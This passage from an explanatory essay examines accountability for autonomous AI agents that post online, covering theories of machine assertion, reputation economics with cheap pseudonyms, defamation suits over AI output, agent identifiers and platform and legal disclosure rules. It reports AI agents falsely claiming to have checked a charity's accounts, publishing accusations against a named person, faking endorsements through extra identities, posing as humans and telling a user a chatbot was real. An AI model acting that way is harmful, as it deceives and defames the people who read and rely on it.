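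Williams and Bayne put machines between asserters and mere instruments. They note that models, like human asserters, defend what they have written, give reasons for it, and withdraw it when somebody shows it is unsupported. They then consider how children learn to assert, and suggest a category of "proto-assertion" for speakers that do some of what asserters do. Current chatbots, like young children, would be edge cases. The comparison helps the donor less than it might seem to, because a small child who says something false has parents nearby, and her listeners know not to rely on her about accounts.

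### Speaking for a person or a company

If agents can't answer for what they write, perhaps somebody else asserts through them. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy whole wheat flour. She has some independence, since she chooses the brand and deals with the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought whole wheat flour should ask her father.

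Nickel divides authorship in the same way. The machine supplies the words, including sentences its designer could never have predicted, and the claim gets its force from whoever is responsible for it. He thinks that responsibility lies with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all". He also foresaw that companies would use this division to avoid responsibility. An airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise might deny that it was bound by the sale, arguing that the system had not reflected its intentions.

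Green and Michel work out when one party can successfully speak for another. In their first example, a tax official writes to tell a taxpayer that they owe $198. The official doesn't need the complicated intentions Grice describes, as long as the state has authorised her and her letter only puts into words what the state is already committed to. If the law sets a 6% tax, the state is committed to demanding $3,000 from anyone with $50,000 of taxable income, even if nobody in government has thought about that particular person.

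Green and Michel imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks about the circumstances, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that such a robot would have something like beliefs and objectives, and that its statements within its authority would be assertions that it makes for the police department. They claim only that machines like this are technically possible, so their paper doesn't support the view that existing systems assert on their own account.

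One objection is that this makes assertion too easy, because a town could appoint almost anything as its representative, even a parking meter. The reply is that appointment isn't enough. A priest can marry a couple because a convention gives his words that power, but warnings and assertions don't rely on such conventions. The robot must therefore also have suitable representations and objectives.

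Another objection is that machines can't assert anything, because anything able to assert must be able to lie, lying is immoral, and machines can't be immoral. Green and Michel answer that a community could practise assertion without a moral rule against lying. They also imagine a police department that programs its robots to insist, in a quarter of disputed cases, that the driver was speeding, whatever the radar showed. The department would then be lying to drivers through the robots.

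Williams and Bayne raise a harder problem, which is that a chatbot could be speaking for any of several parties, whereas it is clear in ordinary cases whom a speaker represents. The candidates for the charity agent are its operator, the author of the agent software, the company that trained the model, and arguably the platform. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an agent as a proxy for the intent of its "author or designer". But OpenClaw's developers had no intentions about village libraries. The operator is the best candidate, because he chose the subject, wrote the persona file and decided that nobody would review the posts.

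Even so, if he is the one asserting, "I have checked" seems to mean that he checked the accounts himself, which he never claimed. It is best read as "my agent has checked them for me", much as a town's automatic letter reports what "our cameras" recorded. He could reasonably make that claim, but only if he had some idea that the agent was making it.

### When nobody wrote, read or approved the sentence

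The table shows how the same post could come about in different ways, and what follows if agents speak for their operators.

| How the post came about | Whose assertion is it? | Who can give reasons for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator read the draft and accepted it | The operator's | The operator, if he checked |
| The operator set a procedure for reading accounts, and the agent followed it | The operator's, as with the tax letter | The operator, by pointing to the procedure |
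| The operator told the agent to encourage giving, and the model invented the check | Doubtful | Nobody |
| A hidden operator told the agent to vouch for the charity | The operator's, but readers can't tell whose | The operator, if readers could find him |

The tax letter can count as the state's assertion because somebody could derive its contents from rules the state had already adopted. In the third row, nothing the operator decided implies that the charity's accounts are sound. Either he asserted something he had never considered, about a charity he may not have heard of, or nobody made the claim that the donor read.

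MJ Rathbun's article is a real example, if the operator's account is true. The operator says they learned what was in the article only after the agent had published it, so it would be odd to say they asserted that Shambaugh was prejudiced. But it would be just as odd to say they had nothing to answer for, since they let a combative agent publish without checking what it wrote.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either the machines aren't speaking and people have misunderstood their output, or the idea of responsibility has to become broader. The dilemma seems avoidable, because people already answer for publishing words they didn't assert. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter without looking at it may owe somebody an apology, although it made none of the letter's claims. The letter at least has a writer who asserted them. With an agent, there may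 be no asserter at all, which would leave only the publisher's responsibility.

This is enough to say whom the donor should blame, but it doesn't give her the reason to trust the charity that she wanted from the post. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, treats responsibility and evidence as separate things, neither of which supplies the other. He proposes that in high-stakes matters, a system should state a flat yes or no only if it can show grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". He asks more of machines than of people because a journalist or an expert can be called to account afterwards, while there may be nobody to hold accountable for a machine's verdict.

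For the charity, the grounds might be a link to the accounts, the year they cover, the auditor's opinion, and the standard for calling the accounts sound. The agent could not have produced these for accounts it never opened, so it would have had to admit that the matter was undetermined. People could also dispute the standard. In Jülich's example of a politician's alleged corruption, a citizen can accept all the evidence and still ask why a payment counts as corruption only above $500,000.

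The proposal has a practical weakness. Jülich himself cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer. A link to the accounts would therefore do little for a donor who doesn't click it. It would help mainly if somebody else did the checking, or if the software blocked the claim from being published without the link. Most posts by agents are also too trivial to justify the trouble.

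*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a similar failure on a smaller scale, in which a model with no access to a calendar states that a meeting is at 3 p.m. The paper treats this statement as a real assertion that carries a claim to knowledge, and so breaks the rules of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn would deny that it was an assertion. Either way, someone who misses the meeting has the same complaint, and the remedy is still to connect the model to the calendar or stop it from giving times.

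The theories differ more over what happens once an operator finds out. Jülich allows that a machine's output may function as a person's assertion if that person suitably authorises or adopts it. The charity agent's operator adopts the claim if he reads the post and replies "I stand by that", but not if he deletes it and says that the agent made it up. Silence is harder to interpret. MJ Rathbun's operator, by their own account, knew about the bad reaction to the article and left the agent running. This doesn't amount to endorsing the accusations, but it gives readers a reason to ask the operator, rather than the agent, whether they are true.

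## Accountability and reputation when accounts are cheap to replace

People often rely on what strangers tell them online without knowing their names. A forum regular or an auction site seller has a record that a lie would damage, and this is often enough to keep them honest. This works only if the record stays with the person who earned it, but the operator of an agent can usually drop a damaged account and open another.

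### When honesty pays

Economists explain the value of a track record with a model of repeated dealings. Suppose an account earns its owner 1 unit, such as a sale, a donation or some attention, in every period that readers trust it. The owner can tell a lie that immediately brings in an extra 10 units, but readers then never trust the account again.

Income that arrives later counts for less. If the discount factor is 0.95, a unit that arrives next period is worth 0.95 now, one in the period after that is worth 0.95², and so on. The account's future income is therefore worth

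0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19.

The owner gains 10 from the lie and loses 19, so staying honest is the better choice. This assumes that readers always find out. If they catch only half of all lies, the expected loss falls to 9.5, and lying becomes the better choice even for someone who can never change accounts.

Suppose a new account costs 2 and readers treat newcomers like everyone else. An owner who lies collects 10, pays 2 for a new account and goes on earning 1 a period. The lie leaves them 8 better off, and they can repeat it with the new account.

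Readers can respond by distrusting newcomers. If a new account earns nothing for its first *n* periods, its future income is worth only 19 × 0.95ⁿ. With a ten-period wait, a liar who changes accounts loses 7.6 in income, which is still less than the 8 gained by lying. With an eleven-period wait, the loss is 8.2, and lying is no longer profitable.

Honest newcomers have to wait too. They also lose 8.2, or 43% of what the account would otherwise be worth, and anyone who leaves within eleven periods earns nothing at all. A higher price for new accounts shortens the wait but doesn't make joining any cheaper:

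| Price of a new account | Periods without income needed to deter the lie | Total cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

To deter lying, starting again has to cost a liar at least as much as the lie gains. An honest newcomer pays the same amount to start once, so the total never falls below 10. If a lie gains enough, no waiting period can deter it. For example, if an account costs 2, a lie that gains more than 21 is profitable even if readers distrust newcomers forever.

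### Friedman and Resnick on cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a community of strangers can't avoid losing some cooperation when identities are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and two cheats get nothing. Everybody can see what each account has done. Some players leave every period and new ones replace them, and anyone can take a new name and look like a newcomer.

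If players can't change names, they can all cooperate by agreeing to cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating after a single act of cheating. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one mistyped key ends cooperation for the whole group.

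The arrangement that remains stable despite occasional mistakes is "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick show that in a large population no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average player stays for ten periods and loses about half a unit of payoff out of a possible ten.

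This loss is much smaller than the one in the example above. Cheating gains a player only 1 in their game. Established players also receive the dues, so a newcomer who stays can recover some of them from later arrivals, whereas in the example nobody benefits while a newcomer waits.

Some communities protect themselves by trusting newcomers less. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who make the newcomer send first. In another of their examples, a girl deceived an online group for parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards the members agreed to prove that they were parents of such babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

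### Why waiting deters agents less

In Friedman and Resnick's model, each player uses one name at a time, but an agent's operator can use hundreds, which undermines the waiting period. Waiting costs a liar 8.2 only if they have no other account to earn from. An operator can open spare accounts in advance and let them age while the main one keeps earning. A spare that costs 2 has cost the equivalent of about 3.5 after eleven periods, so a lie that uses it up still makes a profit of 6.5.

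People have always been able to hold spare accounts in reserve, but an agent can keep them active with harmless posts for very little money. An operator can also buy old accounts instead of waiting for new ones to age, as IntelEye said it had done.

Someone who owns many accounts can also use them to fake a good record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this a Sybil attack, and uses "whitewashing" for abandoning a bad record and starting again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers extra identities to endorse itself. Another agent checks the first agent's score and goes ahead with a deal, because the fake endorsements outnumber a real customer's warning.

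Even an honest record is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. A person who has told the truth for five years will probably do so next month, but an agent's operator can replace the model or rewrite the persona file overnight while the account keeps its followers and history. Void's readers know when its model changes because Cameron Pfiffer runs it openly, but most operators have no reason to announce such changes.

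Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good reputation increases the temptation to cheat, because customers trust a well-regarded agent with more money. They model a remedy in which the agent puts down a deposit and loses it after misconduct. In the example above, a deposit of 8 would remove the profit from lying even if readers trusted newcomers fully. But locking up 8 units costs an honest owner 0.4 a period, or 40% of the account's income. Gatta and colleagues likewise conclude that larger deposits can both discourage cheating and make honest work more expensive.

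ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, sets up public registers of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183, from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator has judged the work. These should suit paid jobs whose results somebody can check. They would be much harder to apply to an argument on a social network, where someone would first have to rule that a post was a lie. The registers also preserve a bad record, but its owner can escape it by creating a new identity, which anyone can do on a public blockchain.

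### What a defamation claim has to prove

When losing an account is too small a penalty to deter an operator, a court can still make the operator pay damages for a false statement. According to the Delaware Superior Court's decision in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation plaintiff in that state must show that a statement was defamatory, reached a third party, referred to the plaintiff, was understood by the third party as defamatory, and caused injury. The U.S. Supreme Court also requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals generally have to show at least negligence.

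An agent makes the state of mind required for defamation difficult to prove. If the operator never read the post, they didn't know it was false, and a court is unlikely to look for knowledge or recklessness in a language model. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, noted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that in a suit against Google, the malice would have to be the company's, not the AI's. The victim can make the company aware of the falsehood by complaining, which makes repeating it riskier. But a complaint comes too late for the first false statement, which may do most of the damage when an agent attacks a stranger.

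Courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh counted nine American suits over AI output by June 2026. OpenAI won the best-known one, Walters v. OpenAI, in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), Tedone lists three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover. The journalist had seen several warnings about errors and worked out that the claim was false. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), Eric Goldman calls the suit bogus but reads the opinion as implying that a company that takes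 steps against such errors can never have actual malice.

In July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He complains of 22 statements by Google's AI products, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. He had complained publicly since December 2023, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements. The judge decided only that Starbuck could possibly win if his allegations were true. Google had accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the court didn't rule on that.

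To show that other people saw the statements, Starbuck relies partly on output from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable and then relying on it. The judge let the figure stand for now because it might be true. The figure would be poor evidence at trial for the same reason that Liv's account of its designers was poor evidence.

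The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) relays a report that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because none of the linked pages made the claims, and it rejected the argument that users could check the links. Volokh thinks American law would allow a similar claim for damages. Section 230 protects websites from liability for information from "another" provider, whereas an AI company helps create its model's output. By that reasoning, GitHub would probably keep its protection when it hosts an outsider's agent, but X would have a much weaker claim to protection for Grok's output.

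An agent's public post should in some respects be easier to sue over than a chatbot's private answer, because many people can see it and they may not have read any warning about errors. But Walters and Starbuck knew which company to sue, whereas the target of an agent's post may face an anonymous operator.

### Judging operators by the care they took

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable results of its actions or ask whether the people behind it behaved reasonably, rather than look for a state of mind in the software. They compare people who use AI to employers, who are responsible for what their employees do at work and for training or supervising them badly. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

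They assign duties by role. The designers of a model should choose training material carefully, test for defamatory output and filter it, much as a manufacturer must avoid defective designs. A warning label would not excuse a careless design. People who publish what a model writes should check it first, and someone who prompts a model to smear a public figure should count as acting with actual malice, whether or not the smear is true.

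Liability is hard to assign when an agent publishes by itself, because no person decides to release the particular text. The supervision rule seems to fit best. A court could ask whether a careful person would have given a combative agent a blog and told it to reply without asking first, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The operator could then be liable without having read the article.

The obvious objection concerns free speech. American courts require actual malice so that people will not censor themselves when they write about the powerful. Ayres and Balkin answer that software has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear. But its operator might, and could switch off an agent that comments on politicians for fear of a lawsuit. The objection is fairly weak when the operator reads none of the agent's drafts, since that person can still write about politicians under the ordinary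 rules. It is stronger when the operator approves every draft, but in that case Ayres and Balkin would largely keep the ordinary rules.

### Agents that could be sued themselves

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have legal rights of their own to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (civil suits for harm), as corporations can. They worry about a catastrophic conflict between humans and much more capable AIs, in which each side would do best by disabling the other first. Small, repeated trades would give both sides something to lose, as in the repeated-dealing model.

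Holding an agent that posts on a social network liable would let a court take its property, but its operator could leave almost nothing in its wallet. If an agent with $50 causes $50,000 of damage, a judgment against it is nearly worthless, and the victim is worse off if that judgment replaces a claim against the operator.

In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a testing ground for "artificial intelligence companies" (AICs), businesses that an AI agent would run (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). An AIC could own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in its own name. According to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, it would have a single human or corporate member, and that member would keep limited liability only under certain conditions. Norm Ai (2026), a company that helped draft the plan, argues that this gives damages "a defined target". The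 Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for the plan comes from Norm Ai's founder and the state official who would run the scheme. Brensing (2026) reports that a pilot using limited companies is under development in Europe.

Shruti Rajagopalan objects that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes her observation that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person. This seems to be the strongest argument against relying on personhood, because the victim of an anonymous agent mainly needs to find a human. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would likewise attribute some AI conduct to people or institutions without making the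 AI a legal person.

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose a way to find the human behind an agent, or at least to tell one agent from another. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 does, and people dealing with that instance could look up information about it. They think identifiers are most justified where systems make payments or contact real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

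To stop whitewashing, an identifier has to lead to the agent's operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents built from the same release share a version number and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's files, so neither identifier can tell them apart. An identifier for the persona would not help much either, since an operator can copy the persona file to a new account.

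*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that identifiers would let investigators act against the specific agent causing harm, but warns that attackers could steal them or use them to find an agent's user. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged such schemes too new to assess. The main weakness of these schemes is that dishonest operators have little reason to join. A site can refuse agents without identifiers, but an operator can get around this by registering the agent as a person, as the influence campaigns did.

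### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Sites that want to stop this also have to check the people behind the accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose tools that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick described a similar scheme in 2001, in which an intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community.

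They explain the privacy part with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has never asked for a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. Alice then opens the envelope and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically. If she uses the pseudonym immediately, the intermediary could guess from the timing that it is hers, so she should wait a while.

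Ford (2015) suggested holding yearly "pseudonym parties", where anyone who turns up receives a random number on a slip of paper without having to give a real name. If all the parties took place at the same time, nobody could collect two numbers.

If each person has one pseudonym for life, a liar can't start again under a new name, so honesty is again worth 19, compared with 10 for lying. Newcomers don't have to wait either. But a forum that wrongly bans someone has then banned them for good. Friedman and Resnick's solution avoids this by punishing a player for one period and then forgiving them, but few moderators would do that with a suspected bot.

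Exclusion is a problem for every scheme. People without identity documents, or who can't travel to a pseudonym party, would lose access through no fault of their own. In Friedman and Resnick's example of an entry fee, some players care a hundred times less about money than others. A player gains 1 by cheating, so deterring the wealthy players would take a fee of 100, but a poor player gains only 10 from the whole game. A well-funded influence campaign would pay such a fee more easily than a student would.

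Anonymity matters most to people who risk something by speaking, such as whistleblowers or members of an AIDS support group. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* adds that real names don't reliably make people truthful and can make polarised arguments worse. These are good reasons not to require real names, but they are weaker objections to lasting pseudonyms. Moore (2018) argues that a stable pseudonym is enough to hold people accountable within one forum, even if nobody can connect it to the rest of their lives. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) proposes that governments reduce anonymity as an account's influence grows. This would spare most ordinary users, but an operator could keep each account's influence low by spreading the same message across a thousand small accounts.

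Evasion is harder to prevent. A credential shows that a person obtained it, but that person can still hand the account to an agent. Someone who never uses a forum has no standing there to lose and might sell their credential for a few dollars. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes combining the two kinds of proof. Each person would get one basic credential, and every agent would carry a link to its owner's, so that others could see when several agents had the same owner. On Moltbook, this would have shown readers that a handful of people owned many of the agents posting in a thread. It would not catch an agent that posts through a bought human account, so sites would have to limit how much any one credential can do, and those limits would also apply to honest users.

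## Platform rules and disclosure laws for accounts run by agents

Few large sites ask users to prove they are people, so an agent's operator mostly has to follow the site's own rules and a handful of disclosure laws. Some of these apply to any account where software does the posting. Others apply to realistic AI-generated images, video and sound that viewers could mistake for recordings. Most of the agents described so far wrote only text, which the rules on realistic media don't cover.

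### X: a label, a named operator and permission to reply

X's developer guidelines require an automated account to show an "Automated" label on its profile, state in its bio that it is a bot and who runs it, and link to a human-managed account. The bot may not pretend to be a person. The label also shows which account manages the bot, according to X's *About automated account labels*.

X's help page attributes the label requirement to the platform's automation rules, but *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, does not mention a label. The help page also still describes the label as a feature for accounts that accept an invitation to a test group. An operator who read only the automation rules could break the label requirement without knowing it existed.

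X's rules limit whom an agent may contact. It may post on its own timeline for information, entertainment or novelty. It may reply to or message people only if they contacted it first or clearly asked to hear from it, and following the account doesn't count as asking. It must let them opt out easily, and it may send only one automated reply per interaction. X forbids automated replies to strangers based on keywords in their posts, and it bans automated likes. A bot that uses AI to write its replies also needs X's written approval in advance.

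aixbt's replies to people who tagged it would probably meet the condition about asking first, though the account would still need approval. ChaosGPT's attempts to recruit internet personalities would not. The AI Village's agents could hardly comply at all, because they mostly clicked through websites as a person would. X allows automation only through its official programming interface and threatens permanent suspension for scripting the site.

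The approval requirement also lets X refuse reply bots that compete with Grok. Eliza Labs' lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether X may exclude competitors.

Many people let an agent use their own account instead of giving it a separate one. Even after a user connects an app to their account, X's rules require the developer to describe the automated actions and get the user's express consent before the app acts there. The developer must also stop when asked and get consent again after any substantial change. X still holds users ultimately responsible for what happens on their accounts, including what an agent does.

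In November 2026, X previewed labels that apply to posts rather than accounts. Michael O'Herlihy, its head of brand safety, showed examples at an industry summit in New York, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. An automatic system would mark posts that seem to involve AI and explain why it flagged them, so that their authors could dispute the decision. The system could label a photograph retouched with AI but miss a post written by an agent.

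### Reddit: registered apps and suspicious accounts

Reddit announced its current approach to automated accounts on 25 March 2026, eleven months after the Zurich experiment came to light. Since 31 March, their profiles have carried one of two labels, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). "Developer Platform App" marks accounts built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or that their developers have registered.

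Reddit later clarified that "app" includes AI agents, which must identify themselves and register. It allows a single labelled account to post automatically but bans using scripts or AI to create accounts. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also requires an app to get a user's explicit consent before sending private messages, and bans it from manipulating votes or sharing an account with a person. Reddit can suspend an app that breaks the policy, along with any associated accounts and forums. In August, it also announced that third-party apps would have to move to its Developer Platform (The Next Web, 2026), which gives Reddit more control over what they can do.

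Reddit has no sitewide ban on AI-written text from human accounts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called such writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). He left each forum to set its own standard. It therefore matters whether a person approves each post. The astronomer's CometNight, which posts unreviewed drafts, would need the App label. CometDesk, whose every post she accepts, could pass as a person using a writing tool, even if she stopped reading the drafts. The Zurich team said it reviewed each comment, so its accounts might also have counted as human, although Reddit had other reasons to object to them.

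If an account behaves suspiciously, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person runs it. The lightest check is a passkey, which requires someone to perform a physical action, such as touching a fingerprint reader. PPC Land points out that a passkey does not prove that different accounts belong to different people, so one operator could unlock many accounts. Third-party biometric services such as World ID offer stronger proof. Reddit says it would use government identity documents only where the law requires them.

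Users reasonably objected to these checks. Reddit could wrongly suspect a person and make them choose between a biometric scan and losing their account, and hostile users could report people with unpopular opinions as bots to force that choice on them.

### Bluesky, Mastodon and LinkedIn

Bluesky asks bots to interact only with people who have tagged them. Its bot label is voluntary, so an operator less open than Void's could easily leave it off.

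On Mastodon, an operator can tick a box in the account settings that marks the account as automated. Volunteers run the servers, and each server has its own rules on bots. If one server bans an agent, its operator can join another or start one, and the first server can then block the new account but not remove it. Other platforms have a similar weakness because new accounts are easy to create, but on Mastodon the operator can also switch to a different administrator.

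LinkedIn's user agreement bans false identities and the use of bots to post, comment or send messages, so an agent may not have its own profile there, even a labeled one. Readers can therefore assume that a person is supposed to be running every profile, but honest operators have no way to disclose that an account belongs to an agent.

### Instagram and Facebook: rules about realistic media

In May 2026 Instagram launched an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that regularly use AI tools. The company said then that the label would not affect how widely it recommended an account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* said a company serious about trust could have required the label or reduced the reach of accounts that declined it.

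On 31 August, Instagram renamed its AI label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of unlabelled accounts that feature AI-generated people, as Clarke (2026) explains in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. Users had complained about profiles they had mistaken for real people. People who appear as themselves and use AI to help make their posts do not need the label.

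On 2 December Meta extended the same penalty to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. If Meta detects realistic AI material that the creator has not labelled, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account. Repeat offenders can face restrictions on the whole account. The rule covers material that someone could reasonably mistake for a real photo, video or audio recording, according to Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*. It now includes images, which Meta said in April needed no label. Creators can add the label or ask for a review, and Meta admits that its detection makes mistakes.

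Facebook also renamed its profile label "AI-generated Page" and will limit Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without the label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

These rules leave two large gaps. An agent that posts only text and uses a drawing as its profile picture has nothing to label. And the penalty works only on accounts that depend on recommendations. It would do little to the automated commenters in the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, which replied to other accounts' posts, or to a chatbot like Big sis Billie, which talks to people in private messages.

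| Site | Does it accept automated accounts? | What must a text-only agent disclose? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, through its official interface | The label, the operator and a linked human-run account | Suspension |
| Reddit | Yes, after registration | The App label | Suspension, including of linked accounts |
| Instagram and Facebook | Partly; Facebook expects personal profiles to belong to people | Nothing under the AI label rules | Reduced reach, for unlabelled AI people and realistic media |
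| Bluesky | Yes | Nothing that it enforces | Removal, for example for unwanted contact |
| Mastodon | Each server decides | Each server decides | Removal from that server |
| LinkedIn | No | Not applicable | Restriction or removal |

### California's bot law and newer state laws

The best-known American law on the subject is California's, which predates language models that could hold a conversation. Since 1 July 2019 it has banned using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its "artificial identity". The ban applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services or to influence a vote.

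California's bot disclosure law defines a bot as an account on which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law sets no penalty, so public prosecutors would normally rely on the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

These conditions exclude most of the agents that have caused trouble. The Zurich bots lied about who they were, but they were neither selling anything nor trying to influence an election. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh without hiding that it was an agent. The Iranian accounts come closer to meeting the conditions, since they posed as Americans and criticised the Republican Party. But a prosecutor would have to show that the posts aimed to influence a vote, and then find the operators. An account like CometDesk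 may not count as a bot under the definition, because a person accepts every post.

Newer state laws drop the requirement to prove an intention to deceive, but they apply to narrower settings:

| Law | In force | What the operator must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, on generative AI in consumer transactions | May 2024, amended 2025 | Say that it is AI when a customer clearly asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
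| Maine, on chatbots in trade | September 2025 | Tell consumers, if a reasonable person could think the chatbot is human | Penalties for unfair trade practices |
| New York, on AI companions | November 2025 | Say that it is not human at the start and every three hours in long conversations | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Say that it is AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

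The companion laws directly address cases like Thongbue Wongbandue's, in which the chatbot Billie repeatedly told him it was real. They cover systems that maintain a relationship with a user, so an agent that posts to everyone would usually fall outside them. The agent Void is a harder case because it remembers the people it talks to. California also requires large AI providers to offer ways to identify images, video and audio that their systems generate, but not text.

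### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure duties of any of these laws. It places some of them on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies or uses it under their own name, and others on the deployer, who uses the system. Under Article 50:

- Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that they inform those people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
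- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes.
- Deployers must disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

People must receive the disclosures required by Article 50 of the EU AI Act no later than their first interaction or exposure. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller companies the lower limit applies.

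Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The amendments also gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

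The duties for iLands are fairly easy to assign. PawLogic supplies the app under its own name and is probably the provider. An owner who creates an agent for fun is a deployer, and the Act exempts deployers whose use is purely personal and non-professional. The duties are harder to assign for an OpenClaw agent, because OpenClaw's developers publish a general program and the operator adds a model, a persona file and an account. If this makes the operator the developer of a new system, the operator becomes its provider and cannot use the personal-use exemption, which covers only deployers. The Act's exemption for free open-source software would not help either, because it does not extend to Article 50.

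The duty to mark text is also hard to carry out on social networks. A text watermark slightly shifts which words a model chooses, and software needs a fairly long passage to detect the pattern reliably. Many posts are too short, and an operator who runs an open model can turn the watermark off.

### India and China

India's rules on "synthetically generated information", which took effect on 20 February 2026, place most duties on platforms. The term covers realistic AI-made audio and visual material. Large social networks must ask users to declare such material, check the declarations by technical means and display a label. A company that knowingly fails to act risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. The definition excludes plain text, so the rules don't require labels on an agent's written opinions.

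China's measures for labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. The company that generates the text must add a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who publish AI-generated material must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden notice, and if they find no notice or declaration but see other signs of generation, they must label the post as suspected AI content. The measures rely on penalties in China's existing internet laws.

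Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer users emotional interaction. Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. These rules resemble the American companion laws more than the bot law, and mostly concern services like Meta's characters rather than accounts that argue with strangers.

### A fundraising agent with readers in California and France

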